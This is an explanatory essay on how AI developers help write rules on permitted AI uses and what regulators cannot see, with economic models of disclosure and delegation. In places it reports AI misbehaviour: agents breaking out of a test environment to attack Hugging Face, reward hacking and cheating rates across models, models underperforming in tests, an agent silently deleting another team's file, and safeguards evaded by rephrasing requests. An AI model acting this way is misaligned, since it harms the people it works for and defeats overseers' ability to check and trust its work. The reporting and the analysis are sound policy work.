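# What regulators do not know when AI developers help write the rules on permitted uses

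## What is a list of permitted AI uses, and how do developers help write one?

Most lawmakers and companies forbid some uses of artificial intelligence, attach conditions to others and leave the rest free. Their rules rarely spell out what people may do with it. A permitted-use list is any rule text that sorts the uses of an AI system into allowed, allowed on conditions, or forbidden. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this. It bans a short list of practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems (those that a firm may sell only after meeting listed safety and documentation requirements), requires openness about some others and leaves the large remainder alone. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, labels that remainder "not regulated".

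An AI use is allowed only if both the law and the developer's policy permit it. One example is software that infers a person's emotions from their face or voice. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law bans it in workplaces and schools and classes emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk. Under the Act, a shop could therefore use it to read customers' moods once the duties for high-risk uses were met. But if the supplier had built the tool on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, the shop would also be bound by Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which prohibits inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons, or with the person's consent.

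The rules on which AI uses are permitted come mostly from four kinds of text: laws and the official guidelines on them, technical standards, voluntary commitments, and developers' own usage policies and contracts. These differ in who writes them, when developers supply facts, and what happens to someone who ignores them.

### Laws and official guidelines

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of member states rewrote parts of it, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026 to ban "nudification" apps, among other changes. The Act is binding, but its wording is general, and whether a particular product falls under a ban or a duty often depends on guidelines. Article 96 requires the Commission to write these guidelines and to pay particular attention to, among others, the sectors the law is most likely to affect.

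Firms supply facts while the Commission prepares these guidelines. In late 2024 it sent out a questionnaire on the bans and on the definition of an AI system. AIOTI's *Consultation guidelines on application of definition of AI system* (2024), an industry alliance's completed form, includes the Commission's request for "concrete examples of AI systems". The Brussels think tank CEPS sorted the answers for the Commission. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports that industry organisations, AI providers and firms that deploy AI made up 47.2% of respondents, and citizens 5.74%. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect.

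The European Commission described its guidelines as non-binding in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) and left authoritative interpretation of the law to the EU's Court of Justice. Still, a firm that finds a product like its own among the examples of acceptable practice can cite that example to an inspector. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come closer to a list of allowed uses because they include examples of systems that should not count as high-risk.

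AFME, a finance trade body, keeps a copy online of the *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, which warns respondents that the Commission may publish their answers and that they should leave out anything confidential. Developers can use the consultation to submit examples of uses, but it is a poor way to report internal failure rates, meaning the share of uses or tests in which a system does something it should not.

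*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable sequence at US federal agencies. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues a final, binding rule.

### Technical standards

A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as testing a product or running a quality system. For the AI Act, the Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes industry's role in shaping them as substantial. While a standard is being drafted, firms share what they know through people who sit on the committee. Firms don't have to follow a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request), but a firm that does is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

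The Commission requested harmonised standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed two deadlines. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had published one, on quality management. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which now start in stages in December 2027 and August 2028.

### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm that no law requires it to make or keep. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, are among the best known in this field. Governments convened the summit, and the companies decided what they would sign.

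Voluntary promises of this sort seldom name a use. They set conditions on how a model is built and released, whatever people later do with it. The Seoul signatories, for example, agreed to set up a framework for managing risks. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief by an officer of the Commission's AI Office, contrasts this with EU rules that specify what a firm must test, when, and how it must document the result. Voluntary promises leave firms more room for interpretation and rely only on optional adoption and public pressure. After signing, a firm chooses which facts to publish or show a government. The Commission also runs a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, in which companies work towards the main duties of the AI Act.

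### Usage policies and contracts

Most people who use AI never see any of these documents. Instead they accept the developer's usage policy, usually with a click. The developer writes this policy alone, and its contract terms state what customers may do with a model.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out bans, conditions and exceptions in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026. Customers may not use its services for political campaigning, real-money gambling or weapons development. They also may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing, employment or migration without human review, and police and intelligence users need OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI grants chosen partners exceptions to some bans, but each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

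Anthropic sets more specific conditions. In eleven areas, including medical diagnosis and immigration status, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. These requirements don't cover general information or some favorable decisions. For example, where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim on the model's recommendation without human review, but may not refuse one without it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) starts from prohibitions.

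OpenAI once came much closer to a literal list of approved uses. Its changelog for 2021 mentions "almost always approved uses", disallowed uses, and requirements set case by case. It also clarified that customers could not build Tweet and Instagram generators. Developers had to register their applications and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration two weeks later, and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. It used to learn what customers planned before they launched and now learns from what they do, but under both systems the company itself collects the information.

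The penalty for breaking a usage policy is loss of service. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end its access. No court or regulator has to approve the rules, and the developer does not have to show anyone the evidence behind a change. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI listed four changes. It said only that it makes such updates to avoid excessive restriction and to protect users better, and it included no figures on misuse.

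Private and public lists resemble each other. OpenAI's bans on social scoring, on predicting crime solely from a person's traits or profile, and on reading emotions at work or school closely track the EU's bans. OpenAI's changelog records an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's first bans began to apply. OpenAI's wording is stricter in at least one respect. The EU's AI Act prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement purposes, while OpenAI prohibits it in public spaces without limiting the ban to law enforcement.

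Developers can negotiate the list with government customers. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a public body's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The resulting list is a contract between the two parties, and its terms do not extend to other customers.

### Co-regulation, self-regulation and direct regulation

These arrangements differ in how much of the work the state does. In direct regulation, a public authority sets the aims, writes the detailed rules, and enforces them. In self-regulation, firms write their own rules, as they do in a usage policy. In co-regulation, a public authority sets the aims, and the regulated firms help write or apply the detailed rules.

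The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced, gave official EU definitions of co-regulation and self-regulation. Under co-regulation, a law "entrusts the attainment of the objectives" that legislators have set to recognised parties in the field, such as businesses, trade unions or campaign groups. Under self-regulation, such parties adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". The agreement ruled out both methods wherever fundamental rights or important political options were at stake. Read strictly, that limit would have fit poorly with current practice, because the AI Act's high-risk category covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and standards committees are now writing much of the detail for it.

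The clearest case of co-regulation in AI is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The OECD calls the code "a co-regulatory instrument" in its entry *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Act sets the duties, and the code explains how to meet them. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up such codes, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". According to Prović, thirteen scientists led the drafting and more than 1,000 participants commented over eleven months.

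Signing the code is optional, but the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafters had failed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells firms that don't sign to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, and to expect that the AI Office may ask them for more information. Breaches of the underlying duties can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Official sources disagree about whether a firm that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. The OECD says it is, but a later text from European Parliament Research reserves that presumption for harmonised standards.

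### Why regulators ask, and why critics object

Regulators let AI developers help write the list of permitted uses because the developers know things that regulators do not. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision has relevant facts that the other lacks. In the usual example, the seller of a used car has driven it for years and knows that the gearbox slips in cold weather, while the buyer has had only a ten-minute test drive. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the example to AI products, which people use with little access to information about their quality. A regulator is in roughly the buyer's position, but also has to decide which uses to permit.

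Expertise is the most obvious thing for regulators to ask developers for. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Speed also matters. Prović explains that a code was chosen over standards because standards bodies can take years, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025.

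Regulators have more difficulty getting access to AI systems without the developer's help, especially when the developer uses them only inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Even a legal power to demand documents helps little if the regulator does not know which company to ask.

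Critics worry that this help leads to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms use their position to shape rules in their own favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces part of the danger to unequal stakes. A new law may matter enormously to the companies it covers and only a little to each voter, so the companies are the ones who take part. The CEPS figures on who answered the Commission's questionnaire fit this pattern. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how capture can grow out of ordinary contact, without corruption, because officials who know less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them. In another version, "information capture", well-resourced firms submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else in the process.

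Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the idea that industry studies overwhelm regulators. It is weaker evidence on whether companies withhold information, because the researchers counted the sources that commenters cited. Their count would not show that a company knew how often its system failed and left the figure out.

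## What do developers know about their systems that regulators do not?

A company that comments on a proposed rule without giving its system's failure rate may be withholding the figure, may never have measured it, or may have no sound way to measure it. A regulator needs to know which, because a legal power to demand documents helps only if the company has the figure.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, separates "gaps in scientific understanding" from "information asymmetries". The scientific gaps are things nobody can yet do, such as training a model to behave reliably as intended, explaining why it gave a particular answer, or detecting every dangerous ability before release. The asymmetries concern what companies know about their training data, internal test results and safety problems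 that came up during development. Scientific progress would not remove the asymmetries, because companies would still decide what to share.

### What developers can see

Companies usually say little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers filtered material on biological threats out of the training data, and the models did not acquire that knowledge. A regulator setting conditions on a model's use in biology would want to know whether the developer had done the same. Outsiders can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage, which suggests the passage was in the data, but they cannot reconstruct the whole collection. Few could afford to train a copy for comparison, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

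Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see how earlier versions performed or which unpublished tests the developer ran. The developer can also test versions that the public never gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, which companies keep for their own research. If an outside tester asks the public version for help with a weapon and gets a refusal, the tester learns something about the safeguard but little about whether the model could have helped.

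Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out everything a model can do. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that the results shift with the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. For example, if each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 15 times has a 54% chance of getting through at least once. The developer knows how many attempts its testers made, but an outsider who sees only the score would have to repeat the tests with more effort to learn whether they missed anything.

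Problems during development are even harder to see from outside. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, lists several. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unrestricted agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure by the company. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Nobody outside the company and its vendors could have measured that gap.

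Near misses reach the public mainly when a company reports them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the documents a developer publishes about a new model), three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. These counts reflect how much each company published and don't measure whose agents behave worse. A regulator that ranked companies by their published problems would penalise the most open one. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

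An incident is harder to keep private when it harms another company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had escaped without attacking anyone, there would have been no victim to tell outsiders about it.

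Logs of real use are probably the most informative of these private records. They can show what people ask a model to do and, if someone checks, how often it goes wrong. Laboratory tests are a poor substitute for these logs. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Outsiders have to rely on what users choose to post. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public sites, including the programming site GitHub. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can show which kinds of trouble occur but not how often.

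### What developers do not know either

Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave or give a firm numerical guarantee that it will avoid a particular harm, partly because tests measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In other experiments, researchers got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models can also underperform in tests, and they can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

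A model that cheats by exploiting a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill that it lacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks.

Cheating is hard to count. Efroni (2026) points out that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Without a method like this, a developer may report a wrong figure in good faith.

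Developers do not know about some flaws in their own systems until outsiders test them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers with access to non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards also found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. A regulator that only asks a company what it knows will miss problems like these, so it also has to ask how hard the company looked or send its own testers.

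### Why companies keep information back

Many of the reasons for withholding information are sound. Bengio and colleagues accept that withholding details of training data can protect intellectual property, competitive position and model security, but add that it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Logs contain users' private conversations. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new model long before its release, or push them to speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, evade them. Independent testers also withhold information. The security startup Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

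Most of these are reasons not to publish a fact, and they are weaker reasons not to tell a regulator in confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, with a delay where timing matters. Anthropic has done something similar with its report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It published a redacted version and gave the full text to METR, whose review includes a section on the redactions (METR, 2026).

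Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove a company's worry that the regulator itself will dislike what it reads. A regulator cannot easily tell whether a company is silent for this reason or for a legitimate one, since the company withholds information in either case. Economists have worked out when such silence should count as bad news.

### What a failure rate leaves out

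Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its medical chatbot gave no dangerous answers in 300 tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The tests therefore rule out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but they do not rule out a rate just under 1%. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

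A system that passes 300 safety tests without giving a dangerous answer could have a very low failure rate, or a rate of zero. But a system that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass the same tests 97% of the time, and at a million answers a day it would still give 100 dangerous ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate consistent with passing every test is three divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. For rare and serious failures, the best evidence is often the record of real use, which the developer holds.

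The regulator also needs to know the denominator, meaning the number and kind of things counted. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. It also reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A developer could truthfully quote either percentage, but the second is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many determined people would break the safeguards.

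Test conditions can greatly change how often AI agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would report a low rate, but a customer who ran them in teams might see a much higher one.

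The wording of the task also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its own ability, with a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", it used the program in none of five. Hoang argues that the first instruction was ambiguous, so the 20 cases may not all count as cheating. The second result is weaker than it looks, because zero uses in five attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

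Regulators also lack information about how severe the incidents are. In the collection of user complaints, an AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A total that combines negligible and severe incidents does little to help a regulator decide whether to allow a use, allow it with conditions or forbid it.

Outside testers can remove some of these difficulties by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures cheating this way. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and from Faisal's report on it.

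| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A rule based on what one developer reports about one model could therefore be badly wrong for another model, even from the same company. Small differences between models mean less. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among models with similar rates is uncertain.

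The tracker has other limits. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker records whether a model cheated in each run, but not how much damage it did. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it. Because the scenarios are Gray Swan's own, the percentages do not show how often these models cheat for paying customers.

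### Models that never leave the company

Gray Swan can test only the models it can access. Leading developers also use more capable models internally. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has disclosed one, "Model 2", which it does not plan to release. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has said that staff using another of its models, Mythos Preview, became four times as productive on average.

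Outsiders can learn about a model on sale from user complaints, researchers' studies and competitors' comparisons, which no company fully controls. An internal model produces none of this evidence, and it often runs with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know about such models, including how long a model works without human direction, what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and which internal uses the company prohibits, in effect a private permitted-use list.

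Regulators who want this information face a circular problem. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, a regulator normally first establishes that an activity falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and punishes breaches. For an internal model, the first step depends on facts such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it. Only the company has those facts, and the regulator cannot compel it to disclose them until the first step is complete.

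The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would oblige developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, but officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill bans non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover internal use. A developer could ignore its duties and run a powerful model internally for years, and the government would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release. California and New York have passed laws that require some reporting on internal use. New York also makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run.

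The problem is milder in the EU. *Internal Deployment Gaps* interprets the AI Act as covering most general-purpose models that companies build into their own internal systems. Under the Code of Practice, however, companies must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. Before that, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of how the company manages risk and reports of serious incidents.

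Regulators in other industries oversee companies before a product reaches the market. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The case for doing the same in AI is complicated because a company may use the same internal model for everyday work and as a research project. A broad duty to report could therefore burden ordinary experiments, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

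Outsiders have examined AI companies' internal systems when the companies agreed to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR is a private organisation with no power to compel companies to provide any of this.

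## When does a better-informed firm tell the regulator the truth?

METR could look inside four AI companies because all four agreed to it. A company that can refuse will think about what a regulator might do with the facts, and a regulator that knows this has to decide how much to believe. Since the 1970s, economists have studied such exchanges as games between one party that has information and another that must act without it. How truthful the informed party is depends mostly on whether the other can check its statements and how much their aims differ.

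*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into two groups: games in which the informed party can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever it says, and games in which it can say anything. Dealings between AI firms and regulators often fall between the two, since a false statement to an official may be illegal even when the official is unlikely to detect it. Economists have also studied when the uninformed party should stop seeking advice and let the informed party decide. A regulator does roughly this when it lets firms draft the detail of a permitted-use list.

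### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a regulator must decide how widely hospitals may use a medical chatbot. Let 0 stand for no use and 1 for the widest use that could ever be safe. The safe scope is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the firm knows where. The regulator wants to permit exactly that scope. The firm wants the safe scope plus a small amount *b*, because it earns money from wider use while other people bear part of the harm. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

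With no advice at all, the regulator does best by choosing the middle, 0.5. Its average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083.

Now let *b* be 0.1 and let the firm send a message that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. The firm cannot usefully report an exact figure. If the regulator believed the figures, a firm with a safe scope of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the firm would respond by adding 0.2, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

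The regulator can still learn something from the firm, however. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to its own, the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. When *b* is 0.1 there are at most two ranges, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the regulator chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A firm whose safe scope is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between them. Firms below 0.3 prefer the low answer and firms above it prefer the high one, so nobody gains by lying. A boundary at 0.5 would not hold, because the regulator would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a firm with a safe scope of 0.45 would want 0.55 and would claim to be in the upper half.

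Within a range of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12. The regulator's average loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 plus 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. Vague advice has removed more than 60% of the loss the regulator would have with no advice.

In this set-up, each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so the regulator learns more from a firm that admits its system suits only narrow uses than from one that calls its system fit for wide use. The regulator can place the safe scope in the bottom 30% after the first claim, but only somewhere in the upper 70% after the second.

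As the two sides' aims move apart, the firm can make fewer distinctions that the regulator will believe. It can credibly distinguish seven ranges when *b* is 0.01 and three when *b* is 0.05. Once *b* reaches 0.25 only one range is left, so the firm's messages carry no information. At 0.3 the regulator is back to guessing 0.5 and losing 0.083. Even when aims are close, the firm's advice may not be useful in theory, because if officials expect noise and ignore the messages, the firm has no reason to make them informative.

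The firm is also worse off when the regulator cannot fully trust it, because the regulator's errors move the decision away from the firm's target too. With *b* at 0.1, the firm's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the firm could commit to telling the exact truth. A firm whose aims are close to the regulator's should therefore welcome outside checks on what it says.

Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that giving the decision maker an imperfect private signal about the truth can make the expert's message less informative. A regulator that starts running its own tests may therefore learn less from what the firm tells it than before.

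Many entries on a permitted-use list answer a yes-or-no question, and there the regulator's position is weaker. Suppose the net benefit of allowing a use is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the firm's payoff from approval is that net benefit plus 0.2. The firm will recommend every use with a net benefit above −0.2. The regulator knows this but still follows the recommendations, because the recommended uses have an average net benefit of 0.4. As a result, one in ten proposed uses is approved despite doing more harm than good. *Accept or Reject* shows more generally that, for such decisions, taking an expert's advice leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision, and that a more biased expert gets more bad projects accepted. A regulator that keeps the formal right to decide on each use may get very little protection from it.

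### Letting the firm choose

When the answer is a matter of degree, the regulator can do better by letting the firm set the scope than by asking for its advice. A firm with free choice picks the safe scope plus *b*, so the regulator's loss is always *b*². With *b* at 0.1, that loss is 0.010, a third of the loss under advice. The firm always overshoots by the same small amount, but its decision uses everything it knows.

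The regulator can do slightly better by setting an upper limit. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström (1977) with proving that in this set-up the best rule lets the informed party choose anything up to a cap. The regulator needs no lower limit because the firm never chooses too low.

The best cap is the scope the regulator would choose if it knew only that the firm had reached the cap. A firm reaches a cap *c* when the safe scope is above *c* − *b*. The average safe scope in those cases is halfway between *c* − *b* and 1. Setting *c* equal to that average gives *c* = 1 − *b*, which is 0.9 here. In 80% of cases the firm then stays below the cap and exceeds the safe scope by 0.1, for a loss of 0.01. In the other 20% it chooses 0.9, and the average loss is 0.0033. The average loss over all cases is 0.0087.

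A larger gap between the two sides' aims changes the ranking of the options. With *b* at 0.3, free choice gives the regulator a loss of 0.090, which is worse than guessing. The best cap falls to 0.7. Under that cap, the firm overshoots by 0.3 in 40% of cases and chooses the cap in the other 60%, for an average loss of 0.054.

| What the regulator does | Average loss, *b* = 0.1 | Average loss, *b* = 0.3 |
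|---|---|---|
| Decides with no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Decides after advice it cannot check | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Lets the firm choose freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Lets the firm choose up to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

If *b* reaches 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which an uninformed regulator would have chosen anyway, and the firm's knowledge no longer affects the outcome.

These results don't depend entirely on the simple numbers. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that, under more general conditions, a single interval of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. They applied the result to the regulation of a monopolist that knows more than its regulator. According to *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), a decision maker should delegate to a better-informed party, rather than just ask its advice, unless their conflict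 of interest is too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty.

For AI rules, the theory supports co-regulation when a developer's aims are close to the public's. A regulator that knows little then gains a lot by letting the developer fill in the detail below a ceiling that the public authority sets. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since legislators set the bans and standards committees fill in much of the detail. The theory does not support letting firms also decide where the ceiling goes, and it suggests a lower ceiling where firms earn more from uses that harm others.

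Regulators will not know *b*, but a cap based on a wrong guess can still be better than no advice. Suppose a regulator believes that *b* is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, when *b* is really 0.3. Its average loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap and 0.083 with no advice. A firm may also want rules that are too strict, for instance because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Then *b* is negative, and the regulator needs a floor instead of a cap.

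Delegation works only if the regulator leaves the firm's choice alone afterwards. When a firm with *b* at 0.1 chooses 0.6, the regulator can work out that the safe scope is 0.5 and will be tempted to cut the permission back. A firm that expects this will treat its choice as advice, and the regulator's loss returns to 0.031 at best. Lawmakers in this field find it hard to promise that they will leave a decision alone. The EU, for example, amended its AI Act within about two years of adopting it.

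*Authority and Communication in Organizations* also reports that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that a firm facing a veto proposes whatever will survive it, so its proposal reflects the facts less closely. Public authorities usually keep some veto power over AI rules that firms help to write, as the Commission did with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They have reasons of democratic accountability for doing so, which the theory leaves out.

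### Facts that the regulator can check

A firm's position changes when the regulator can verify its claims. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a seller facing a buyer, or a company facing its regulator. The seller or company chooses which data to show but cannot falsify them.

Suppose three firms have systems that fail in 1%, 5% and 20% of uses. The regulator knows these rates but not which firm has which. If all three stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 8.7%, for each. The 1% firm can do better by showing its test results, so it does. The average for the other two is then 12.5%, so the 5% firm has a reason to show its results too. The regulator can then work out the last firm's 20% rate even if that firm stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

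Milgrom describes the regulator's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that the regulator assumes a firm withholds information only when the information is very bad. The firm's best reply is therefore to disclose everything, even without a legal duty to do so, provided that communication places no burden on the firm and the regulator can tell when the firm is holding something back.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman) covers both disclosure and warranties, which can convey quality without any test report. A promise to pay $100 for each failure costs a firm an average of $1 per use if its product fails 1% of the time, and $20 if it fails 20% of the time. A developer's willingness to accept liability for a use is therefore some evidence of how often its system fails there, even if the regulator never sees the test results.

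Milgrom's second condition in particular fails for AI, because a silent developer may have no result to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would not help competitors. The best-known answer from that line of work is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding information from one who has none.

Suppose half of all firms have never tested their systems, and that whether a firm has tested is unrelated to quality. The 1% and 5% firms still disclose their results if they have them. The silent group now contains all the untested firms, whose average failure rate is 8.7%, and the tested firms with a 20% rate. Untested firms make up three quarters of this group, so its average failure rate is ¾ × 8.7% + ¼ × 20%, or 11.5%. A tested 20% firm would rather have the regulator assume 11.5% than know the true rate, so it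 stays silent, and the regulator can't tell it from an untested firm.

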